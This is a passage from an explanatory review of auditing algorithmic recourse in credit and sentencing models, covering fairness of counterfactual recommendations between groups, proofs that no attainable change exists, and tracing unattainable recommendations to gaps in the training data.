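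Sharma and colleagues offer a test for cases where a protected attribute matters but would not reverse the decision by itself. They search for the nearest approval twice, once with race fixed and once with race free to change. For one person in the census data, letting race change reduced the distance to the nearest approval from about 1.6 to 1.15, which suggests that the model puts this person at a disadvantage because of their race. For another person, the distance stayed the same.

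Fragkathoulas and colleagues also counted which features change. In the census data, recommendations for women often changed relationship status, while those for men rarely did. Goethals and colleagues, using a different model and generator, had found that marital status most distinguished women's recommendations from men's. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a single generator, although both results could reflect a peculiarity of the dataset they share.

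### The same person in another group

All these measures compare people who may differ in much more than sex or race. Ustun and colleagues reduce this problem by matching men and women on outcome and predicted risk. In a linear model, two people with the same risk score need the same improvement in that score, so any difference in difficulty comes from the features they can change to achieve it. But even matched people can be hard to compare. In one of their pairs, the woman could get approved by cutting her loan from $7,432 to $3,684 along with several other changes, and the man by cutting his from $15,857 to $7,968 along with a different set of changes.

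*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) instead compares each person with a twin: the same person as they would have been with a different protected attribute. This requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on its causes and on a background term for everything else about the person. The auditor infers the background terms from the person's record, switches the protected attribute, and recalculates every feature that depends on it. Recourse is individually fair if the cost is the same for every person and their twins, so the measure of unfairness is the largest difference:

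unfairness = max |cost(x) − cost(x′)|

Here x is a refused person and x′ is one of their twins. If the model would approve the twin, the twin's cost is zero. The costs are also causal, meaning they account for changes that bring about other changes. For example, a person whose income rises will probably save more too, so they may need a smaller raise than a simple distance suggests.

The paper uses an example about income to show that fair predictions do not imply fair recourse. A bank approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, and this rule predicts the true outcome perfectly. Incomes in both groups are centred on the cut-off, but they are spread twice as widely in one group:

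income relative to the cut-off = U in the first group, 2U in the second

U is the person's background term and follows a standard normal distribution. The bank approves half of each group and makes no mistakes. Switching someone's group never changes the decision, because doubling a number doesn't change its sign. The model therefore passes the usual tests of fair prediction. But a person with U = −1 is 1 unit short of the cut-off in the first group and 2 units short in the second. On average, refused people are 0.8 units short in the first group and 1.6 in the second. The difficulty of recourse depends on this distance, which does not affect the prediction unless the person crosses the cut-off.

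Equal averages don't guarantee fairness to individuals either. In another of the paper's examples, the model refuses half of each group and recourse is equally difficult in both, so burden shows no gap. Yet every refused person would have been approved if they had belonged to the other group.

The researchers applied their definition to the census data with a model that did not use the protected attributes. They took ten refused people from each of eight groups, formed by sex, age and nationality, and compared each person with seven twins. The cost of recourse differed by 24.32 on average and by 61.53 at most. The largest difference was for a woman aged 38 or older from outside the United States, who worked 25 hours a week without pay. She was told to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. Her twin, an American man in the same age bracket who worked about 36 hours a week in the private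 sector, was told to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5.

The size of that difference means little because it depends on the scale used. The reported cost of 67 is exactly the increase from 25 to 92 hours, so the calculation seems to treat one more hour of work a week as equal to one more level of education. On another scale, the man's degree could easily have a higher cost than the woman's extra hours (a later section discusses disputes over cost). The difference in content is more informative, since she was told to work almost four times as many hours while he was told to study.

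This definition is hard to apply because nobody observes the twins, so the result depends on assumptions that data cannot fully test. In the census study, the researchers adopted a causal diagram from earlier work and estimated the equations from the data, and their framework assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Estimation may be a smaller problem than these assumptions, since in simulations where the researchers knew the true equations, the estimated ones mostly led to the same trends. But an auditor of a real lender has no true equations to check against, and two experts may draw different diagrams.

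Kavouras and colleagues consider the approach impractical for this reason. Goethals and colleagues also avoid causal models, and they add that discrimination law in several countries does not require a causal link to the protected attribute, so a causal test may miss discrimination that a court would recognise.

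## How can an audit prove that no attainable change exists?

An average recourse cost cannot describe people who have no recourse, so an auditor has to find them first. A generator is a poor tool for this because even if the model rejects all 10,000 combinations of changes it tries for a refused applicant, an untried combination might work. DiCE, a generator that works with any kind of model, reports such a failure with the message "no counterfactuals found for the given configuration, perhaps try with different parameters". Kothari and colleagues point out that a software bug could also cause the failure.

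Some search designs cannot prove that no attainable change exists. A generator that searches only among people in the data misses every combination of features that nobody in the data has. Another common design generates a large batch of changes and then discards the impossible ones, so it misses any change outside the batch.

### Yes, no and undecided

Kothari and colleagues treat verification as a separate task from giving advice. For a person x, a model f and an action set A(x), a verifier returns one of three answers:

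- Yes, if it has found an action a in A(x) for which f(x + a) = 1.
- No, if it has proved that f(x + a) = 0 for every action a in A(x).
- Undecided in all other cases.

To prove that no attainable change would alter the model's decision, an audit must rule out every action in A(x), the set of changes the person can make. One example is enough to prove that such a change exists. If a search returns only an impossible recommendation, the question remains undecided, because a change outside A(x) is no evidence about the changes inside it.

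A finding that no attainable change exists also remains valid if the auditor later discovers more constraints. Learning that an applicant cannot work longer hours, for example, removes actions from her set, which can only invalidate a finding that she does have an attainable change. Kothari and colleagues therefore audit only with the constraints that apply to everybody, which an analyst can identify from the description of the data. They advise using the result to flag models that leave some people no attainable way to change their outcome, and never to certify a model as safe. If the parties to a dispute disagree about the constraints, the auditor can repeat the test with only those they all accept.

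### Listing everything a person can reach

To prove a no, Kothari and colleagues list the person's whole reachable set:

1. Start a list with the person's current feature values.
2. Ask a solver for the smallest action that satisfies all the constraints, other than doing nothing.
3. Add the resulting point to the list, and add a constraint that excludes this action from now on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solver proves that no action is left.
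5. Query the model on every point in the list.

The solver is a program for integer optimisation, which a later section explains. Its proof in step 4 guarantees that the list is complete, a guarantee that an ordinary search doesn't provide. If the model predicts refusal for every point on a complete list, no attainable change can alter the prediction.

Three yes/no features in the German credit data record whether someone has a savings account, whether it holds at least 100, and whether they have a guarantor. Each can change from no to yes but not back. The features have eight combinations, but two are impossible because they put at least 100 in an account that doesn't exist. For a man who starts with no for all three, the solver finds the five other combinations he can move to, then reports that there are no more. Including his current values, there are six points to query.

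Lists like this grow exponentially with the number of features. Twenty yes/no features that can all change freely produce more than a million points. Kothari and colleagues therefore split the features into blocks that have no constraints in common, list each block separately, and combine the results. In the example, the two savings features form one block with three possible states and the guarantor forms another with two, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 points. The 20 yes/no features become 20 blocks of two states each, which leaves only 40 states to list. Features with a causal link must stay in the same block. In the HELOC data, home equity credit records published by the scoring company FICO, a borrower can leave the category "late payment within the last year" only by letting a year pass, which also adds a year to the account history.

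Splitting reduces the solver's work but not the number of model queries needed to prove that no attainable change exists, since the model's decision depends on all the features together. Proving that one does exist takes fewer queries, because the auditor can stop at the first approval.

The reachable set does not depend on the model, so an auditor can build the lists once and use them to test any number of models. The auditor can also stop a list early. A partial list can still prove that an attainable change exists, but if it doesn't, the answer is undecided. Kothari and colleagues suggest making partial lists for everyone first and completing them only for the people who remain undecided.

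The method works only if every feature has a limited number of possible values. Kothari and colleagues meet this condition by dividing continuous features into bands before training their models, so that monthly income, for example, becomes "at least 3,000", "at least 5,000" and "at least 10,000". The proof is then exact, but only for models that use only the bands. If a model uses exact income, testing one value in each band can miss another value that would change the decision.

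*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) removes this restriction by testing a random sample of reachable points instead of the full list, so it gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. If 1% of the points a person could reach led to approval, 300 random draws would miss all of them with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If all 300 draws are refused, an auditor can be fairly confident that less than 1% of reachable points lead to approval. The auditor still can't rule out approval, because an applicant needs only one such point and it may be rare.

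### How common fixed predictions are

Kothari and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three credit datasets and listed the reachable set of every person in the data. The table gives the share of refused people whose refusal no attainable change could reverse.

| Data | Records | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
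| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. The random forest has the highest rate of fixed predictions on two datasets and by far the lowest on the third, so no type of model is reliably safer. On HELOC, its rate is nine points above XGBoost's with no gain in accuracy, since its error rate on new cases is slightly higher (28.8% against 27.8%). Each person's reachable set is the same for all three models, so the differences must come from the models' decision boundaries.

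Some of the constraints that Kothari and colleagues call indisputable are open to dispute. For the German data, they treat the size and duration of the loan as fixed, although an applicant can ask for a smaller loan, as Ustun and colleagues recommended to people in the same dataset. For HELOC, they hold constant an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, which would presumably improve as the borrower paid off debts. Relaxing these constraints might give some of the people in the table a way to get approved. Accounting for personal circumstances would have the opposite effect, because many people cannot make every change that is physically possible. The table also covers all refused people together, so it cannot show bias against any group. To detect such bias, an auditor would have to calculate the share separately for each group, such as men and women, and report it next to the burden.

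An audit that leaves out constraints can greatly undercount the people who have no way to get approved. On HELOC, Kothari and colleagues tested the logistic regression with the method of Ustun and colleagues, which can prove that no change exists for a linear model but only handles constraints on one feature at a time. With the simplest constraints (unchangeable features, whole numbers, and upper and lower limits), the method found that 0.1% of refused people had no recourse. Adding the rule that some features can move in only one direction raised this to 14.1%. Under the full set of constraints, including the links between features, 22.2% actually had no recourse.

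### What DiCE returned for the same people

The complete lists can also be used to measure how often a generator errs. For the XGBoost model on HELOC, DiCE gave impossible advice (a loophole) to 42.1% of refused people and failed to find an existing option (a blindspot) for another 21.1%. The table shows how these errors relate to fixed predictions, as percentages of all refused people. Some cells are differences between published figures.

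| DiCE returned | People with an attainable change | People with a fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A possible change | 15.2% | 0% |
| An impossible change | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Nothing | 21.1% | 21.6% |
| Total | 77.7% | 22.3% |

Of the people who received impossible advice, 98% had a real option that DiCE did not report, so an auditor would have been wrong to take that advice as a sign that the model had shut them out. DiCE enforces some constraints on single features, but Kothari and colleagues attribute the impossible advice to constraints that involve several features at once.

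An empty result was more informative. About half of the people for whom DiCE returned nothing had a fixed prediction, compared with 22.3% of all refused people. An empty result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a lender who took it as proof of a fixed prediction would be wrong about the other half.

Kothari and colleagues consider loopholes the more dangerous error because nobody notices them. The lender passes on the advice, and the applicant later discovers that it is impossible to follow. Reading the recommendations first will not always catch the problem, since about 27% of people got one that changes five or more features. A solver can check any single recommendation by testing whether some allowed action leads to it. Kothari and colleagues think blindspots are unlikely to do harm because the failure is visible. This seems too optimistic, since a lender might respond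 to an empty result by telling the applicant that nothing can be done, which on these figures would be false for a fifth of the people refused.

### Groups instead of individuals

An auditor can use reachable sets to check only the people whose records they have. A bank may find that everyone in its training data has recourse, start using the model, and then refuse a new applicant who has none. Lawless and colleagues developed a method called ReVer to rule this out for whole groups, such as all women over 60 who have missed a payment. It establishes whether everyone who could belong to the group has recourse, nobody does, or only some do.

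ReVer works for linear models and relies on a proof by contradiction. Suppose a model approves anyone whose savings score s reaches 10, and any action a can add at most 5 to the score. An auditor asks about people with a score of 4 or less. For one of them to get approved, three things would have to be true:

s + a ≥ 10,  a ≤ 5,  s ≤ 4

Adding the last two gives s + a ≤ 9, which contradicts the first. Nobody in the group has recourse, and the auditor did not have to examine a single individual. A result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a contradiction is always available when it is needed. For any system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b, either some x satisfies them all, or there are weights y ≥ 0 with

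Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1

which means that the weighted inequalities add up to the false statement 0 ≤ −1. In the example, all three weights are 1.

ReVer searches for the weights and the limits of the group at the same time, and returns the largest group for which a contradiction exists. If scores are whole numbers, this group is everyone with a score of up to 4, because a person with 5 can just reach 10. ReVer can then exclude this group and look for the next one. It outputs a simple range for each feature, and a developer can read these ranges as a description of a confined region.

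The lemma covers only continuous quantities, but most features in these datasets are yes/no. Checking every combination of the 42 yes/no features in HELOC separately would mean more than four trillion cases. Lawless and colleagues prove that, under the most common kinds of constraint, ignoring the requirement that features take whole-number values does not change the answer. This leaves four cases for HELOC, and checking a group takes less than five seconds on average.

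They then measured how much an audit of individual records misses. They divided the HELOC data into 155 groups by features that people cannot change, and checked every training record in each group. The audit cleared a group if everyone on record had recourse. It cleared 91.6% of the groups, but ReVer showed that only 54.2% guaranteed recourse to every possible applicant. The other 37.4%, or 58 groups, were wrongly cleared because each could include an applicant with a fixed prediction. Checking 100 randomly generated people per group instead of the real records reduced the share wrongly cleared to 12.3%.

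However, these hypothetical applicants rarely turned up. In the half of the data that Lawless and colleagues had set aside, people with fixed predictions appeared in only 1.9% of the 155 groups after the audit had cleared them. ReVer considers every combination of feature values that lies within the observed ranges and obeys the constraints, and some of these may be as unrealistic as an income of £18,000 with debts of £70,000. Lawless and colleagues reply that a model in use is applied to far more applicants than a small test set contains. They also found that the audit missed more real cases when the training data over-represented people likely to be approved, as a lender's records tend to do. The 37.4% is best read as the share of groups where a problem is possible.

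For the Give Me Some Credit data, ReVer proved that in 18.3% of 715 groups, nobody could get approved. The unchangeable features were age, number of dependants and any history of late or missed payments. Such a finding is more useful for diagnosis than an overall rate because it shows who is affected. But there can be too many descriptions to read. Lawless and colleagues found at least 100 confined regions in each dataset when they searched among all plausible applicants instead of within predefined groups.

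### Young men in Pennsylvania

ReVer needs no personal data, so outsiders can use it on any linear model whose formula is public. Lawless and colleagues used it this way to find the two confined regions in Pennsylvania's sentencing risk instrument, one of which covers men aged 21 to 25. Their constraints were loose in the instrument's favor, even letting people erase past convictions, so the finding that no attainable change would alter the prediction in these regions is hard to dispute.

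The published rules suggest how this happens. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives men one point and women none, and requires fewer than 5 points for a low-risk rating. If the lightest possible record adds nothing, being 21 to 25 must add exactly four points, since five would also rule out a low-risk rating for women of that age, and three would allow one for men. The point for being male then keeps men of that age from a low-risk rating, even with the lightest record.

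A team of students at Carnegie Mellon University who reviewed the instrument recommended removing that point. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing refused after calculating the effects. Men reoffend more often than women (35% against 26%), and without the point the share of women rated low-risk would fall from 30.5% to 17.3%. Men's ratings would stay the same, because the Commission sets its thresholds relative to the average score, and the cutoff for low risk would drop from 5 points to 4. A 23-year-old man with the lightest record would go from 5 points to 4 and still miss the low-risk rating. If the inference about age is right, a 23-year-old woman with the same record would also miss it. Removing the point would make the instrument treat men and women alike, but more people would have a fixed prediction.

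It is also unclear how much these men lose under the risk instrument that Pennsylvania courts had to use from 1 July 2020 (*Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*). Lawless and colleagues treat low risk as the desirable outcome, but the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* attaches the same note, "Additional Information Recommended", to low-risk and high-risk cases, and no note to those in between. According to the Code's *Preliminary provisions*, the extra information may help a court to identify candidates for alternative sentences, and the Commission "expressly disavows" using the instrument to increase punishment. So a young man with a light record loses a prompt for the judge to look at his case more closely, which is less than losing a lighter sentence. The judge can order a report on him anyway, and must give a reason for not ordering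 one if it is his first offence. Still, the Commission found that judges ordered such reports in fewer than a third of all cases, so the prompt could matter.

ReVer uses no data on outcomes, so it cannot show whether the rating is accurate. The Carnegie Mellon team found that 16% of the people the instrument classed as low-risk went on to reoffend. If young men with the lightest records reoffend no more often than that, their rating is wrong. If they reoffend much more often, the rating is accurate for the group, and the only possible objection is to judging individuals by their age and sex.

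### When is a fixed prediction unjust?

If a verifier returns "no", nothing a person can do will change the decision under this model and these constraints. This rules out a poor search by the generator as the explanation, but it does not identify the cause. In the earlier example, the fixed refusals of the 42 older reapplicants could result from either missing records or an accurate model.

Fixed predictions are sometimes desirable. Kothari and colleagues note that a platform wants its filter to keep blocking malicious accounts whatever superficial changes their owners make, so the auditor runs the same test and hopes to find that no attainable change alters the prediction. For lending and hiring, they argue from equality of opportunity that access deserves protection even when protecting it has drawbacks. A lender might answer that a past default is a fair reason to refuse someone, even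 if the person can't erase it. Much depends on which feature blocks the person, since people bear some responsibility for a default and none for their age. How long the block lasts also matters. A man of 25 will leave his age band within a year without doing anything, whereas someone refused for being over 60 will only get further from approval.

In medicine, a model's injustice may have little to do with what patients can change. Lawless and colleagues cite a Financial Times report from November 2023 about the model that allocates donated livers in the United Kingdom. By their account, it discriminated by age and kept all young patients from getting a transplant, no matter how ill they were. This is weaker evidence than the Pennsylvania result, because they rely on the newspaper and did not run ReVer on the model. Livers are also scarce, so whether a patient gets one depends on who else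 is waiting, and an auditor would have to compare patients with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. If the account is right, recourse is the wrong standard for judging the model, because nobody would advise a patient to become more ill to qualify. The problem would be that the model failed to respond to illness, which should have moved a young patient up the list.

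## How can a recommendation be traced to a gap in the training data?

To check whether missing records explain a refusal, an auditor can count the real cases that resemble the refused people and the recommendations they receive. If there are none, the auditor still has to find out why.

A region of the feature space without training cases may contain people who were never sampled, such as those who never apply to the bank. It may contain applicants the bank refused, in which case the bank never learned whether they would repay (the selective labels problem). Or it may contain nobody, because the combination of features is impossible, such as being 25 with a 30-year credit history. The loan records look the same in each case, so the auditor needs other evidence to distinguish them.

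| Why the region is empty | Applications | Outside data, such as a census |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sampled these people | Few or none | Some |
| Nobody recorded their outcomes | Some, all refused | Some |
| The combination cannot occur | None, apart from data entry errors | None, and a rule explains why |

Outside data rarely include features such as late payments, so an auditor can often check only part of a combination. A region that is nearly empty in every source may still contain a few real people. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) points out that some meaningful cases are genuinely rare and that historical data may include few people from some groups.

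In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed a way to list thinly covered regions, which are the most general combinations of values with fewer records than a chosen minimum. They applied it to sex, age, race and marital status in the COMPAS data, which contain the criminal records of 6,889 people. With a minimum of 10 records, they found 65 such combinations, 19 of which involved only two features. For example, the data contain just two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times.

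A human expert then removes the combinations that cannot occur. Asudeh and colleagues excluded everyone under 20 who was not single, but some teenagers do marry, so this step can remove a small but real group from the list of gaps. Their method also counts records regardless of outcome. An auditor of recommendations should count favourable outcomes separately, because a group with 500 defaulters and no repayers would pass the coverage check even though the model has no examples of repayers from that group.

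### Connection to real cases

A model has to give a decision for every point, including those far from any training case. It may therefore approve a small pocket of the feature space that contains no repayers and is surrounded by refusals. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, designed a test for recommendations that land in such pockets. They call a recommendation justified if a path connects it to a training case that the model correctly approved, and the model approves every point on the path. Since a program cannot check infinitely many points, they replace the path with a chain of short steps from the recommendation e to the training case a:

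e = e₀, e₁, …, e_N = a,  with d(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) < ε and f(eᵢ) = f(e) throughout

Here ε is the longest step allowed. These chains run through artificial points, rather than real cases as in FACE, and show whether the recommendation is in the same region of approvals as a real case.

To measure how common unjustified points are around an applicant, Laugel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They find the nearest training case that the model correctly approved. Its distance from the applicant sets the radius of the search.
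2. They draw many random points within that radius and keep those the model approves.
3. They group points that chains of short steps connect. Points in the same group as the real case are justified.
4. For the remaining groups, they widen the search to the next-nearest correctly approved case, and repeat this until each group either connects to a real case or stops growing. Groups that stop growing are unjustified.

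The result depends on the settings. Sampling too few random points can miss a pocket, and using too large a step can skip over a strip of refusals and make a pocket look connected.

When this test was run on four datasets, 29% to 81% of the people or cases tested had unjustified points nearby, depending on the data and the model. The 81% figure came from recidivism data, where on average 27% of the nearby points with the opposite prediction were unjustified.

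They then tested three generators on cases where at least a quarter of these nearby points were unjustified. On the recidivism data, only 2% to 6% of the counterfactuals the generators returned were unjustified. On a small dataset of iris flowers, 30% to 37% were unjustified. The danger was therefore common in this early study, but on the recidivism data the generators returned unjustified points less often than a random choice of nearby points would have.

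An unjustified recommendation does not prove that data are missing, because the way a model is trained can also create pockets. On the Boston housing data, 63% of cases had unjustified points nearby when the model was a random forest, but only 29% did when it was a support vector machine. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, also deliberately created pockets by choosing an extreme setting for a model of the iris data, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals were then unconnected to any real case.

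Training several models on the same records can help trace a recommendation to a gap in the data. If their predictions for a recommended point differ, the data do not determine what the decision there should be. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this instability, called epistemic uncertainty, as a sign of how close a counterfactual is to the training data, since such uncertainty often results from sparse data.

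A recommendation can also pass the test when it is far from all the training data. A logistic regression approves every point on one side of a straight boundary, so a path through approved points connects any two of them. Under such a model, an income of £18,000 with debts of £70,000 would count as justified although nobody in the data has a similar combination.

### Measures of support

Distance to real cases can catch what connectedness misses. In the *Issues* paper, Laugel and colleagues propose the ratio

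P(e) = d(e, a₀) / d(a₀, a₁)

where a₀ is the nearest training case that the model correctly approved, and a₁ is the nearest other such case to a₀. A value around 1 means that the recommendation is about as close to a real case as that case is to its neighbour. For one iris flower, one generator's counterfactual scored 0.82 and another's scored 12.98. Most of the second generator's results were unremarkable, with 86.7% scoring between 0 and 3, so an average would have hidden the few extreme ones.

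The ratio counts all real cases the same way, even if none of them belongs to the applicant's group. The table shows a made-up example of this, in which a bank advises two applicants to save £2,500 more. The distances are based on income, savings and debts, but not age.

| | Applicant aged 45 | Applicant aged 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the recommendation | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Distance to the nearest approved repayer | 0.4 | 0.5 |
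| Distance from that repayer to the next one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio P | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Approved repayers within a distance of 1 | 60 | 45 |
| Those in the applicant's own age group | 38 | 1 |

The two recommendations have the same cost and similar ratios, but the support for the younger applicant's comes almost entirely from older people. Young borrowers with the same finances may repay just as reliably, but one record is too few to tell. Even if only half of them repaid, a single record would still be a repayment half the time. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30 records per group and a recommendation of 20 to 50 for small subgroups in surveys.

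Requiring recommendations to stay close to real data can also change how groups compare. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) notes that the smallest change that meets this requirement can never be smaller than the smallest change without it. Two groups may therefore need equally large changes without the requirement, but once it applies, the group with fewer nearby repayers may need larger ones. An auditor who compares the groups only without the requirement would miss this difference.

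### Which records widen the gap between groups

Low support shows that there is little data near a recommendation, but it doesn't show that the training records made recommendations harder for one group. Researchers test whether the records had that effect by changing them and seeing how the model changes.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer give each training record a score for how much it widens the gap in recourse cost between men and women. The score uses the Shapley value, a method of dividing a joint result among its contributors:

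φᵢ = average over random orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

S is the set of records that come before record i in a given order, and V(S) is the gap under a model trained on S. A positive score means record i tends to widen the gap.

Computing this exactly would require training a vast number of models, so Artelt and Hammer train a neural network one record at a time. After each record, they measure the gap again and attribute the change to that record. They repeat this in many random orders and average the results. To avoid generating counterfactuals after every step, they estimate how much each person would have to change to get the other decision from the difference between the network's raw scores for the two decisions.

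They tested the method on the German credit data, with seven numerical features and five ways of splitting the records into training and test sets. They measured the gap between the hardest recommendation for any man and the hardest for any woman, so the gap depends on just two people. The choice of generator mattered a great deal. The largest gap was 13.06 with a generator that returns the nearest real case with the other prediction, but 2.97 with the method of Wachter and colleagues.

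They then took the split with the largest gap, removed 1% to 30% of the training records, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and retrained the network. The gap shrank, whereas removing random records did not reduce it significantly. Predictive performance fell, but much less than when they removed the records that contributed most to it.

This is good evidence that particular records can cause a difference in recourse, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The scores were calculated from refused people in the test set and the improvement was measured on the same set, so the gap might shrink less for new applicants. The method can score only records that exist, but it may still help to find what is missing, because records with strongly negative scores narrow the gap, and a lender could try to collect more like them.

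A record can have a high score without being wrong. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) found that removing as few as two training records could invalidate up to 95% of the recommendations from popular generators. Somebody may also have tampered with the data. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes how altered training data can make recourse harder for everyone, for a subgroup or for a single person. If a handful of records causes the difference between two groups, an auditor should check those records before concluding that others are missing.

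Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, look for sets of records that share a short description. They score each set by the share of a model's bias that disappears when the model learns without it:

responsibility = (bias with the set − bias without it) / bias with the set

Although they measure bias by differences in predictions and errors between groups, not by recourse, their result for the US census data helps to explain some odd recommendations. One of the sets of records most responsible for gender bias consists of husbands who work less than 40 hours a week for the federal government. They trace the bias to the fact that the data report household income, which makes married men look like high earners. If they are right, the advice to get married that appeared in audits of the same data could reflect how the census recorded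 income, a problem that more records of the same kind would not correct.

### How many records a refusal depends on

Avksientieva (2025), in *REACT*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, counts how many training records a model would have to unlearn before it reversed a decision. To unlearn a record means to remove its influence from the model. For each person, the method works like this:

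1. It trains many models on random subsets of the records. From their results, it estimates how much each record pushes the decision about this person in one direction or the other.
2. It ranks the records by how strongly they support the current decision. It removes the top 1, 5, 10, 100 and so on, and retrains the model each time.
3. It estimates the number of removals at which the decision flips, and adds 10% as a margin.

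REACT then summarises the counts in a table. The first row gives the average for everyone, and each later row adds the subgroup that most improves how well the table describes the counts. Subgroups with unusually high or low counts therefore appear near the top, and the user does not have to choose a protected attribute in advance.

Avksientieva applied this to a model trained on 31,655 census records. For about 11% of the people in the test data, removing fewer than 100 records reversed the prediction. But among low-income predictions that could be reversed without removing all the data, the median number of removals was 24,723. Predictions for women took more removals than average to reverse.

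The unlearning counts did not single out any racial group, but REACT's analysis of recommendations for the same model did. When people could change only their occupation and type of employer, they needed 1.31 changes on average, but Black adults needed 1.37 and people from Mexico needed 1.67.

In a second study, a model predicted whether Toronto police would strip-search people they had arrested. Predictions of a search flipped after fewer removals than predictions of no search. Race and sex appeared in the top subgroups only among people predicted to be searched. Avksientieva suggests a connection with the model's higher error rate for this group.

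A count is hard to interpret as evidence of a data gap. A low count may show that a refusal rests on a few unusual records, and Avksientieva acknowledges that a high count may reflect either a real pattern or a bias throughout the dataset. A group with few records could have a low or a high count, depending on whether the model learned its refusals from those records or from everyone else's. Very high counts are especially hard to interpret, because removing 24,723 of 31,655 records leaves only 22% of the data, and a model trained on so little may differ from the original in many ways unrelated to the person's refusal.

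### Adding records and retraining

The most direct way to test whether a gap in the training data explains a group's unattainable recommendations is to add records for that group and retrain the model. The auditor then checks whether refused members of the group who were not in the added records now receive attainable recommendations. The constraints, cost function, recommendation generator and overall approval rate must stay the same. Because almost any retraining can shift the decision boundary, the auditor should also train a second model for comparison, adding the same number of records from other groups.

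If attainable recommendations appear only after the training data includes the group's own records, the gap was at least part of the cause. If they don't appear and most of the people added default, the refusals probably reflected real risk. If they don't appear even though most of the people added repay, the model may need more records, or its features may not distinguish repayers from defaulters.

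The added records must contain new information. Copying the records of the group's few existing repayers may move the model's decision boundary, but it cannot show how other members of the group would behave. Getting that information means collecting data on people nobody sampled and lending to some of the people the lender always refused.

No published study seems to have collected new records for a poorly covered group, retrained the model and then measured recourse. In the closest experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained credit models with and without data on young adults. Comparing the two shows that restoring missing records can make recourse much easier, but the researchers had created that gap themselves.

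Asudeh and colleagues added records step by step, but measured accuracy instead of recourse. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the COMPAS data and trained models with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others. With none in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of the 20. Accuracy for these women rose as the researchers added records, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. Because the test included only 20 women, one changed prediction moves their accuracy by five percentage points, so the exact gain at each step is unreliable.

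A broader study found that leaving a group out of the training data often matters less than this suggests. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight comparisons on seven datasets. They measured the gap in true positive rates, the share of people with a good outcome for whom the model predicts one. The gap grew significantly in only two comparisons, and the larger increase was from 0.08 to 0.21, for women in the census data. It shrank in one comparison and did not change significantly in the other five, including the one for young applicants in the German credit data.

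This weakens the assumption that having few records of a group must harm it. A model can do well on a group missing from its training data if the same features predict the outcome for that group as for everyone else. But true positive rates do not measure recourse. A refused person can end up much further from approval without any change in those rates, so the result does not contradict what Ustun and colleagues found.

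When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the census training data as low earners, the gap rose to 0.21, the same as when they removed all the women. In six of the eight comparisons with this much mislabelling, leaving the disadvantaged group out produced a smaller gap than including it, although most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. An auditor who adds records and sees no improvement should therefore check whether the outcomes in those records are correct before ruling out a gap in the training data.

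## When does a bad recommendation say nothing about bias?

Lending to people whom a model would refuse is a slow and expensive way to find out whether data are missing, so it makes sense for an auditor to first rule out causes that involve neither bias nor missing records. A gap between groups can come from the generator, the cost function, the refused people's starting points, the choice among equally accurate models, or chance in a small sample.

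### Errors in the search

Suppose the easiest changes that would get refused applicants approved have an average difficulty of 2 for both men and women. If a generator finds those changes for the men but returns changes averaging 3 to the women, the auditor sees a gap that doesn't exist. If the easiest changes really average 2 for men and 3 for women, but the generator returns changes averaging 3 to both groups, the auditor misses a real gap. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) point out in *GLOBE-CE* that low coverage can also mislead in both directions, because the average includes only people for whom the generator found a recommendation.

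These errors can be large. In one comparison, two generators worked on the same neural network, trained on credit card data from Taiwan. One found changes for 99.8% of the refused people at an average cost of 4.2, and the other for 98.5% at an average cost of 1.3. An auditor with only the first generator would have overstated the difficulty about threefold.

In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) measured how much such differences affect the gap between groups. They used five datasets and labeled one group in each as unprivileged.

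| Data | Records | Unprivileged group | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 800 | Women, and men who are not single | Single men |
| Taiwan credit | 7,000 | Women | Men |
| HELOC | 7,000 | Credit history under 180 months | 180 months or more |
| Give Me Some Credit | 25,000 | People under 35 | People of 35 or over |
| Census income | 32,561 | Women | Men |

On 75% of each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which builds decision trees one after another. From the remaining records they took up to 50 refused people per group and ran three generators on each of them, which produced 3,357 recommendations:

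- What-If returns the nearest real case with a favourable outcome.
- NICE also starts from a real case, but swaps features one at a time to keep the number of changes small.
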